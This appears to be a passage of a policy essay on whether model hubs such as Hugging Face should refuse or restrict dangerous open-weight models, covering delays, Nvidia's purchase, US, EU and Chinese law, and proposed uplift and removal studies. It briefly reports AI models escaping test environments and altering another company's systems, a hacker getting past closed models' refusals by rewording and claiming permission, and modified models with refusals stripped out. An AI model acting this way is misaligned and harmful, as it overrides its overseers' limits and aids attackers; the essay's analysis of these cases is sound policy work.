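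How long a delay needs to be depends on the test. The British and American institutes published preliminary cyber results for Kimi K3 seven days after its launch and before the promised date for its weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out 34 days after Z.ai announced the model and nearly three weeks after the weights became public. A delay of about a month would have been long enough for both. It would be too short for a laboratory trial in biology, which needs eight weeks for the sessions alone, plus time to recruit participants and analyse the results.

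A delay applies everywhere when the developer agrees to it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. If a hub delays a model against the developer's wishes, users will just go to another site. A hub's best option is probably to require outside testing as a condition of launching a model promptly, since developers want to reach its users.

Identity checks would be a lot of work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million monthly downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face. At five minutes each, checking them would take 250,000 hours a month, or about 1,500 full-time staff. Many of those downloads are probably repeats by the same users or by automated systems, so a hub would do better to check each account once, as banks do.

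Even a strict check stops working once one approved user posts a copy. Derivatives don't reliably keep the original's restrictions when people upload them again, according to the framework. A hub could at least apply the same check to every copy it can trace. It shouldn't leave the choice to the uploader, who may want the model to spread. The altered GLM-5.3 that stayed up in November already required users to accept conditions, and its maker advertised that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

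Warnings mainly protect honest people from accidents. According to the eSafety Commissioner, Hugging Face users can see malware scan results before they download a model. A hub could show capability test results in the same place. That would help a company choose what to run on its network, but it might also help an attacker find the best model.

Hugging Face's policy lists "unranking" as an enforcement action, according to ConductAtlas. Because downloads are concentrated in a few models, losing a place in the rankings could sharply reduce the audience for an obscure derivative. It would have little effect on the audience for GLM-5.3, which newspapers around the world had written about.

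In rare cases of very widespread abuse of a security tool, GitHub may also restrict access to a particular copy to disrupt an ongoing attack. This can work when the attackers' software fetches files from GitHub during the attack, but it can't stop a model that they are running from their own disks.

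## Who should decide that a model may not be hosted?

Someone can believe that a model is too dangerous to distribute and still object to a hub deciding whether to host it. On this view, the developer should withhold the model or a government should ban its release, and hubs should host whatever the law allows.

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the free website software Drupal, argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Developers would answer for testing and releasing a model, and companies that build products with it would answer for what they let it do. Distributors such as Hugging Face would answer only for where a file came from and whether anyone has tampered with it.

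Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence both that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access elsewhere. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one would.

One of his own examples gives distributors a larger role. In many US states, a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. But unlike a bartender, a hub can't tell which of its users is dangerous, so it can only refuse everyone.

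Several reasons favor leaving the decision to the law. Voters can replace a government and courts can overrule it, while Hugging Face's managers are unelected. Governments also have specialist testers and intelligence about attackers. A hub that fears bad publicity may remove too many models, since the uploader and users bear most of the loss. An uploader in the US has no general right to appeal to anyone outside the company.

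A government that licensed models might have to offer such an appeal. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but still wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. The US Supreme Court required such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to prove its case, and a court had to decide promptly.

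Governments don't always act this carefully. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two closed models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order came in a secret letter, without warning, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. A hub that published its rules and its reasons would have been more open than the government was.

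### The reply that hubs already choose

Hubs already remove models under their own content policies, so critics of neutral hosting can say that a capability rule would only add another reason for removal. If Hugging Face refuses a model, the uploader can still take it to ModelScope. A hub's mistaken refusal therefore does less harm than a mistaken government ban, but its correct refusals also achieve less.

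The reply is more convincing for a small hub than for the largest one, whose refusal could deprive a little-known developer of most of its audience. It is also more convincing if someone other than the hub has judged the model dangerous. A hub could announce in advance that it will act on findings by bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, give its reasons each time, and let an outside panel hear appeals. The hub would still be using private power, but it would not be deciding alone what counts as dangerous.

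Leaving the decision to the law also assumes that a relevant law exists. If a developer wants to publish a model and no government has acted, a hub that waits for legislation will distribute the model in the meantime.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest model hub, for $12.93 billion. The deal has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that it still needed regulators' approval.

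Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform, support models "from every model builder" and not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. The last promise matters because Hugging Face also works with rival hardware. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls this neutrality a big reason developers use the platform.

Nvidia's interests make the hub's decisions harder to trust, whether it hosts a model or removes it. People who download a large model need chips to run it, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep popular models available, including dangerous ones. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million, which suggests that Nvidia expects other benefits, and more demand for chips is an obvious candidate. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article on Chinese models,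 reports that Huang told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used".

But Nvidia has also published more than 500 models of its own on Hugging Face, and *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says Nvidia is in talks to buy or invest further in Reflection AI, the maker of Beam. If Hugging Face then refused a model from Moonshot on safety grounds, Moonshot could reasonably suspect that Nvidia wanted to remove a competitor, much as GitHub's removal of the Exchange code looked self-interested to security researchers.

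The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. While that inquiry continues, Nvidia's lawyers would probably prefer that the company keep hosting a rival's dangerous model, because they would have to explain its removal.

Nvidia's dealings with China raise a further doubt. According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He returned as chief executive on 1 December. Nvidia may also find it hard to refuse if officials ask it to take down a Chinese model, because it needs Washington's permission to sell its best chips abroad.

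Nvidia could still make Hugging Face a better gatekeeper by helping it test models. Huang offered Nvidia's engineering help with safety and model evaluation, and the company could easily pay for tests that smaller hubs can't afford. People would have more reason to trust the results if an outside body ran the tests and Hugging Face published every refusal to host a model.

### US plans and the industry letter

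No US federal rule appears to require a hub to test models for dangerous abilities or to refuse to host models that have them. State laws such as California's put their duties on developers.

The closest thing to a duty on hosts was an executive order that the Trump administration considered in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the order would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have cut off US access without a licence. Colleagues who wanted to protect innovation blocked both ideas.

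The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived debate over government restrictions on open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied wanting a ban on open weights, and supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

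The other side replied on 24 July with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Hugging Face, Meta and Microsoft. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI. The letter argues that open weights lower prices, give customers control over their own data and let defenders use models as capable as the attackers'. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues against prohibiting open weights.

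The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This would mean waiting until harm is observed, which suits ransomware better than biological threats. Many signatories also make money from open models, and two of the first 25 own or run large hubs. The letter is good evidence of what the industry wants, but it adds little evidence about how dangerous the models are.

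The government backed off. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Several of these plans were based on where a model came from or whether its maker had copied an American one. A rule on those grounds could remove a harmless Chinese model and leave up an American one that was better at hacking.

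The administration's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open models either. It provides for a 30-day government review of closed models before release and explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to open weights.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticizes the exemption using an example from Meta. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that letting more people run a model is no reason to test it less. This is a strong argument for testing, but it leaves open who should act on a bad result.

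The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, came in September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Meta and Nvidia both publish open-weight models, so the accord may affect how some of those models are made. Hugging Face, Z.ai and Moonshot are not among the six, and the commitments Reuters describes cover companies' internal controls, not what a hub may host.

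### EU law

The EU's AI Act covers open models but puts the duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the market. Providers of free, open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. In that case, they must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A Chinese company that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a French one.

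Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model to an online repository, not the company that runs the repository, as the model's provider. A hub that only stores other people's models therefore has no duty to test them under these provisions.

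Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on hosting services, a hub is generally not liable for illegal material that users upload if it doesn't know about the material or removes it promptly after finding out. The hub must let people report such material, but governments can't require it to monitor everything it stores. A model isn't illegal just because it has dangerous capabilities. But if the European Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model, a hub that knew about the order and kept hosting the files might lose its protection from liability.

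The same law gives uploaders some of the rights that critics of private gatekeeping want. A hub may set its own rules, but it must state them in its terms, apply them objectively and proportionately, and explain any removal to the uploader. Platforms above a certain size must also handle complaints and cooperate with outside dispute bodies, whose decisions aren't binding. A hub as small as Civitai would probably be exempt from these two duties.

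The strictest duties, including regular assessments of the risks a service creates for society, begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face is probably below that threshold, since it has fewer than half that many users worldwide, although the EU count would include visitors without accounts. Özcan and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for the risks of open weights. That still seems right for hubs, because European law has many rules on how to remove a model but almost none on when a model is too capable to host.

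### Where export controls can work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". For example, the June order took effect at once because every user reached Anthropic's models through Anthropic's servers. Z.ai could not have obeyed a similar order for GLM-5.2, which it released within days of the June order, because users run their own copies.

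The legal basis for such orders is also uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says that treating access to a model as an export is novel. *The open weight paradox* explains that an earlier US rule, from January 2025, covers the weights of some closed models but excludes published weights. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, the government isn't enforcing that rule.

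Khawam's principle can be applied to each stage between the chips that train a Chinese model and the person who uses it.

| Stage | Rule tried or considered | Effect on a Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | US limits on chips | May slow later models, but not those already published |
| Publication | China's draft export controls | Could stop a model before anyone has a copy |
| Download | Removal from US and European hubs | Removes those copies and leaves the rest |
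| Rented computing | A ban on US cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers | Could hinder people who lack their own hardware |

The US government is already tightening controls on the first stage. Tang reports that a US rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users. The rule is a response to Chinese companies renting American chips abroad because they can't buy them.

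Cloud companies may be better placed than the hub to control access to the very largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Few amateurs own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it. A cloud company can also cut off one customer without denying the model to everyone else. This would not stop people from running smaller models on their own hardware, or attackers from renting from a company that doesn't vet its customers.

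### A hub rule and Chinese models

MacCarthy thinks a US ban on models that fail safety tests could work because people would need a platform like Hugging Face to get the weights or a company like Amazon to run them, and both are subject to US law. He compares the ban to gun control, which saves lives even though some criminals still get guns. But one person with a copy of GLM-5.3 can supply thousands of others, which no one can do with a single smuggled gun. ModelScope is also outside the reach of US courts, and MacCarthy himself calls offshore facilities the real enforcement problem.

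A rule imposed after publication would therefore mostly affect companies that obey the law and casual attackers who don't look for the model elsewhere. A rule announced in advance might do more. Z.ai and Moonshot want customers in the US and Europe, and would lose some of them if the main Western hubs and cloud services stopped hosting their models. If hosting depended on passing a test, they would have a reason to test before publishing. This is plausible, since Z.ai already held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. The incentive would weaken if Western users got used to downloading from ModelScope.

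The Chinese government has more direct control over these companies. On 16 October, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies must already register before exporting any of them. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Read strictly, that could cover a successor to GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 itself wouldn't be affected, because the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release.

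China's government may not interpret its export rules strictly. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes an account linked to China's state broadcaster as saying that both companies had registered and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad, and that most AI technology would stay free to export. The government will also judge exports by its own interests. It might block a model because of its training data and approve another that worries U.S. hospitals.

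MacCarthy proposes that the US and China agree on narrow technical limits, much as their police forces already cooperate against online scams. Governments most need a rule on Western hubs for Chinese models, because they can regulate American and European developers directly. But without such an agreement the rule would be weak, since Chinese models are the easiest to get elsewhere. A hub rule could do more about obscure derivative models, which are less likely to reappear on another site.

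## What evidence should change each side's mind?

Any hub, developer or government deciding about a model has to rely on facts that nobody has measured well. The dispute over hosting splits into five factual questions. For each, we can name in advance a finding that should change the mind of a defender of neutral hosting and one that should change a gatekeeper's.

| Question | Should move a defender of neutrality | Should move a gatekeeper |
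|---|---|---|
| How much uplift? | People with the new model succeed twice as often as people with the best existing open-weight model | A much larger trial finds almost no difference |
| Uplift to whom? | Most of the gain goes to people who had no comparable help before | The gain goes to people who already had equally good tools |
| Does a hub's refusal reduce it? | Downloads across all sites fall by more than half and stay down | Other sites replace the lost downloads within weeks |
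| How fast do defences adapt? | Most targets are still exposed when open-weight models can attack them | Defenders close most of the gaps first, and successful attacks stop rising |
| How much legitimate use is lost? | Nearly all honest users find a good substitute within days | Many defenders and researchers go without |

No single finding is enough to decide whether a hub should host a model. For example, the break-even rule implies that large uplift is a weak reason to refuse a model if the refusal stops nobody.

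How much a model adds to the risk depends on whether the people it helps already had an equally good alternative. In hacking, help for novices is generally more alarming than help for experts, because states already employ experts. In biology, a trained person who still can't make a weapon may be more dangerous with a model's help than a novice is.

The speed of defence is hard to measure. Counts of repaired flaws, such as those from Project Glasswing, don't show which flaws attackers would have used. In cybersecurity, a better measure would compare how long users take to install a fix with how long an open-weight model takes to develop an attack from that fix.

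Commey recommends measuring how much safeguards hinder legitimate work separately from how much they deter misuse. Hugging Face could test the hindrance with little effort by repeating its analysis of the July breach with a smaller open-weight model and with a closed model under vetted access.

### Conditions that defenders have stated

Hugging Face came closest to stating conditions in 2024, when it told NTIA what would make open weights riskier than a developer's service. One of its three conditions is that software can recognise malicious output. That condition is still not met in cybersecurity, since providers' filters couldn't distinguish Hugging Face's own investigators from attackers. Requests for help with a dangerous virus are probably easier to recognise, so biology comes closer to meeting all three conditions.

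The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has been less specific. When an interviewer asked him in May 2026 whether developers should ever hold back weights for safety, he answered that current models are safe to release and that fears about GPT-2 were overblown too (*Hugging Face's Clem Delangue on Open Source AI and the LLM Bubble*, 2026). He also predicted that everyone would probably be using Claude Mythos within months without destroying the world. Something close to this happened in August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and no such catastrophe has followed. But lesser harms wouldn't refute his prediction, so it doesn't help a hub decide when to refuse a model.

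Delangue would rather regulate applications than weights, The Next Web reports. An AI hiring tool should obey employment law whatever model it runs on. Regulating applications works for companies, but a criminal with a model on his own computer has no product for a regulator to inspect.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, has given conditions that others can check. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026), he accepted that cyber abuse might be a "red line" above which releasing weights becomes "morally grey". He was unsure how much special expertise had gone into Mythos and how much important software people could repair during months of private access. He asked for research on whether open-weight models were keeping up in cyber, and for independent measurement of what Mythos and Project Glasswing had achieved. If open-weight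 models were keeping up and the defensive benefit was weak, he wanted better monitoring and, if needed, regulation of those particular abilities.

Much of what has happened since points towards that last step. AISI and Epoch AI both found that open-weight models were no more than about seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview by training an existing base model further, so the special expertise can't have been very rare. Lambert had also expected cost to limit the number of attackers, guessing that a model of Mythos's size would need around 100 Nvidia H100 chips at about $10,000 a day. But Epoch AI rented GLM-5.3 from hosting companies and paid about $1,000 for each working Firefox attack. The defensive benefit is still disputed, and few independent studies have measured it.

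Lambert changed his mind about the capability lag. In April he expected the best open-weight models to fall further behind in general ability, but in July he estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap had shrunk to three to five months. He didn't become much more worried. He thought an open release of Mythos would do relatively minor harm at that point, and that the serious danger would come from an open-weight model alone at the frontier. GLM-5.3 was not alone at the frontier, because Anthropic already had newer models. In November the UK reported a rise in attacks, which were mostly preventable and used familiar methods. That rise fits "relatively minor" if the phrase is read broadly. There is now a good case for targeted monitoring under Lambert's April conditions, but hubs can go on hosting under his July ones.

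It is harder to say what evidence would change Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's minds. In 2024 they and their co-authors asked critics for evidence of marginal risk and set out a procedure for assessing it, which did find such a risk for fake nude images. Their later work rests on a broader claim, that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when developers build it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that parts of their framework may eventually need revision. They also acknowledge that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", and a thesis that is nearly true by definition can't help a hub decide which models to carry.

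Their newest statement is easier to test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want defences that go beyond limiting the spread of highly capable models, because they expect those models to remain widely available. Good evidence that removals sharply reduce availability would weaken that reason.

Meta has changed its stated threshold. Under its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, a model crossed the threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, a model crosses it if it would "substantially contribute" to one. The new wording is stricter because a model can contribute substantially even when other models would help just as much. In April, however, Mitchell reported that Meta wanted to be sure its open releases didn't add new levels of risk, which again means comparing them with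 what already exists.

*Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that in August, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 five days after launching it as a closed model, and set up an independent board structure for releases. Fortune suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the decision is better evidence about competition than about risk.

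### Safety researchers who would allow some releases

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, but he still won't campaign against these releases. He thinks they would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid, which killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would account for 30,000 of these deaths, and the rest presumably comes from a larger increase, worse pandemics and copycat attacks.

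Greenblatt thinks the benefits probably outweigh even this. Outside researchers can use open weights to study how to keep AI under human control, and he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. But he calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, so he doesn't campaign for the releases either.

He expects his view to change once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. Models that greatly accelerate research on new biological weapons would probably change it too. The benefits of open weights would also shrink if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

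Closed models may be approaching some of these conditions. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July, which is part of what surviving independently would take, and Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced biological attackers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan report that expert reviewers rejected papers produced by leading AI agents. That doesn't rule out a 1.5-fold speed-up in research, since a model can save researchers a lot of time without writing a good paper by itself. No open-weight model clearly meets any of the conditions yet, but open-weight models lag closed ones by months, so one could do so soon after a closed model does.

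In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten is neutral on open weights because he predicts that governments will ban them after a first serious incident, so he thinks campaigning beforehand wastes effort. He expects AI to double the effectiveness of biological attacks before it multiplies it by 1,000, and he expects someone to cause a small disaster in between.

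Alexander himself raises the best objection to his argument, which is that biological attacks are so rare that nobody may attempt one during the interval. If there is one attempt every two years on average and the interval lasts a year, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. Alexander thinks AI might also raise the rate of attempts somewhat. If it rose to four a year, the chance of no warning would be only 2%. His argument therefore depends heavily on how often people attempt attacks, which police and intelligence agencies could partly measure.

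He also expects hacking alone to alarm governments enough. This autumn's reports of AI-assisted attacks haven't yet led to a rule about what hubs may host, which is slight evidence against his view. Defenders of openness also have a reason not to wait, because Özcan and colleagues warn that one misuse could end openness altogether.

On the gatekeeping side, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants release decisions to depend on tests. His July post for the company calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and mentions research on modular training as a possible way to make other models safer. If skilled testers tried and failed to restore a dangerous ability after such training, he would have a reason to accept more releases. But he doesn't specify what result would count as dangerous, so it is hard to hold him to his position.

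Good tests are also rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

### An uplift trial with four groups

A good trial would give everyone internet access and randomly assign them no model, a closed model with its safeguards on, the best existing open-weight model, or the new open-weight model. The testers should first remove the refusals from both open-weight models, since one skilled person can do that and share the modified model with everyone else.

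These invented success rates show why all four groups are needed.

| Internet only | Safeguarded closed model | Existing open-weight model | New open-weight model | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | None of the models helps with this task |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | An earlier release did the damage, and refusing the new model adds little protection |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% | People refused the new model could use the closed one |
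| 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | The case for refusing the new model is strong, if refusal works |

A trial could realistically find that the closed model helps just as much. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of questionable skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got around those by rewording his requests and insisting that he had permission. Both models were closed, so no hub could have stopped him by refusing to host an open-weight model. Uren believes the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs locally, and a trial like this could test that.

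The harder the task, the more participants the trial needs to detect a doubling of the success rate. If 20% of people with the existing open-weight model succeed, the trial needs about 82 people in each of its four groups, or 328 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. If only 6% succeed, roughly the rate in Active Site's laboratory trial, detecting a rise to 12% takes about 356 people per group, or more than 1,400 in all.

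It takes more participants to show that a new model adds little risk than to show that it adds a lot. If both open-weight groups of 82 had a 20% success rate, the new model could still plausibly be 12 percentage points better or worse. Narrowing that margin to five points would take about 490 people per group, or nearly 2,000 in total. At the 156 hours that Active Site allowed each participant, this would be around 300,000 hours of laboratory work, which nobody will pay for at every release. Cyber is the better place to start, because attacks on a simulated network might take each person a day.

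The trial's results could be misleading for several reasons. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so people with "only the internet" may get help from a model. Participants with the closed model must be free to try to trick it, because attackers would. Volunteers may give up sooner than someone with a grievance. A trial of novices is also weak evidence about trained people, who need a trial of their own. The developer also has to provide the model before publishing the weights, or the result will come too late to affect the release.

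### A study of what removal does

Hugging Face told NTIA in 2024 that platforms can gate or remove models, "drastically reducing availability". NTIA pointed out that copies survive a removal, so the relevant evidence is how far availability falls.

For six months before and after a removal, a researcher could collect weekly data on downloads from all the main hubs, new copies of the weights, use through hosting companies, and attacks in which investigators identified the model. Much of this data is private, so the hubs and hosting companies would have to cooperate.

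The study should also compare the removed model with similar models that stayed up, because interest in any model fades. Suppose weekly downloads of the removed model fall from 10,000 to 4,000 across all sites, while those of the similar models fall from 10,000 to 8,000. The removed model would probably have fallen to about 8,000 anyway, so the removal halved its downloads.

A hub with many models to remove could get stronger evidence by removing them in random order. If it had decided to take down 200 altered models for breaking its rules, it could spread the removals over several months and compare the models already removed with those still waiting. It should immediately remove any that look urgent and leave them out of the study. The results would apply to obscure derivatives, not to a famous model like GLM-5.3.

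If total downloads stayed down after a hub removed a model, and misuse fell, defenders could no longer say that people will get the model elsewhere. If downloads recovered within weeks, gatekeepers should focus on developers and hosting companies instead of hubs. The worst result for gatekeepers would be a lasting fall in downloads with no change in misuse, since it would suggest the removal had mainly stopped honest users.

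Misuse is the hardest part to measure. If investigators linked ten attacks to the model before its removal and six afterwards, the drop could easily be luck. With 16 attacks in total and no real change in the attack rate, a fall at least that large would happen about 23% of the time. Attackers can also keep using old copies for months, so a short study might miss a real effect on newcomers. A better model might come out in the same week and draw users away, or news of the removal might send people looking for copies. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, so researchers should count users rather than downloads where they can.

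### How to avoid learning anything

Defenders of neutral hosting can dismiss almost any finding by choosing a newer baseline. If GLM-5.3 adds a lot compared with GLM-5.2, they can wait for the next model and compare it with GLM-5.3 instead. Naming the baseline before the test, and also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, would prevent this.

People can also avoid changing their minds by citing past false alarms. Lambert and Delangue both recall that people thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. That is a fair reason to trust those forecasters less, but it isn't evidence about a model that has produced working attacks on a current browser.

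Gatekeepers can make the opposite mistake and dismiss every year without a catastrophe as luck. How much such a year should change their minds depends on the risk they predicted. Suppose a gatekeeper thinks it equally likely that open-weight models create a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe and that they create none. Three years without a catastrophe should lower his probability that the 10% risk is real from 50% to 42%. If the risk he fears is only 1% a year, the same three years should lower that probability from 50% to about 49%, so he is right to barely change his mind.

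Someone who predicts a frequent harm, such as a wave of ransomware from a particular model, should be clearly less worried if a year passes without it. Someone worried about biological attacks, which would be rarer, could predict more frequent events, such as arrests of people who had used a model to plan an attack, or suspicious orders for synthetic DNA. If none of these increased, their estimate of the risk should fall.

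### Disagreements that would remain

Suppose one policy causes 1,000 deaths every year and another creates a 0.001% yearly chance of killing 100 million people. The expected number of deaths is the same, but some people would pay far more to avoid the second because society might never recover from it. Others would treat the two alike, and no experiment can show which group is right.

Greenblatt's trade also means accepting likely deaths in the next few years in exchange for a smaller chance of losing control of AI later. Someone could accept all of his estimates and still think that wrong. He thinks a company shouldn't make that choice alone and suggests an impartial body, such as a citizens' assembly.

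People also fear different kinds of power. Alexander worries that without open weights, users would become "corporate serfs" of a few AI companies, and Lambert objects to relying on one private company to secure essential infrastructure. Amodei most fears authoritarian governments having the strongest models, and thinks whether the weights are open is irrelevant to that danger. Researchers can count how many companies control access and how many users they turn away, but those counts don't determine how many attacks are worth tolerating to have more companies controlling access.

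Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone put any open model on Hugging Face and deal with catastrophic risks. This slightly overstates the case, since governments can also reduce the risks by other means. Greenblatt thinks much better screening of DNA orders and customers could remove most of the danger from models that help amateurs, though not from models that help with advanced weapons research. But anyone who would host every model, regardless of what it can do, has to accept the risk that remains after those other defences.

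A hub's managers might also worry about complicity, and not want to supply a model even if they learned that refusing it would stop nobody. Someone who cares only about consequences would say that refusing then achieves nothing and inconveniences honest users. Others would say the hub should still refuse, just as a shop shouldn't sell a knife to a man who plans to use it on his neighbour, even if the shop next door will.
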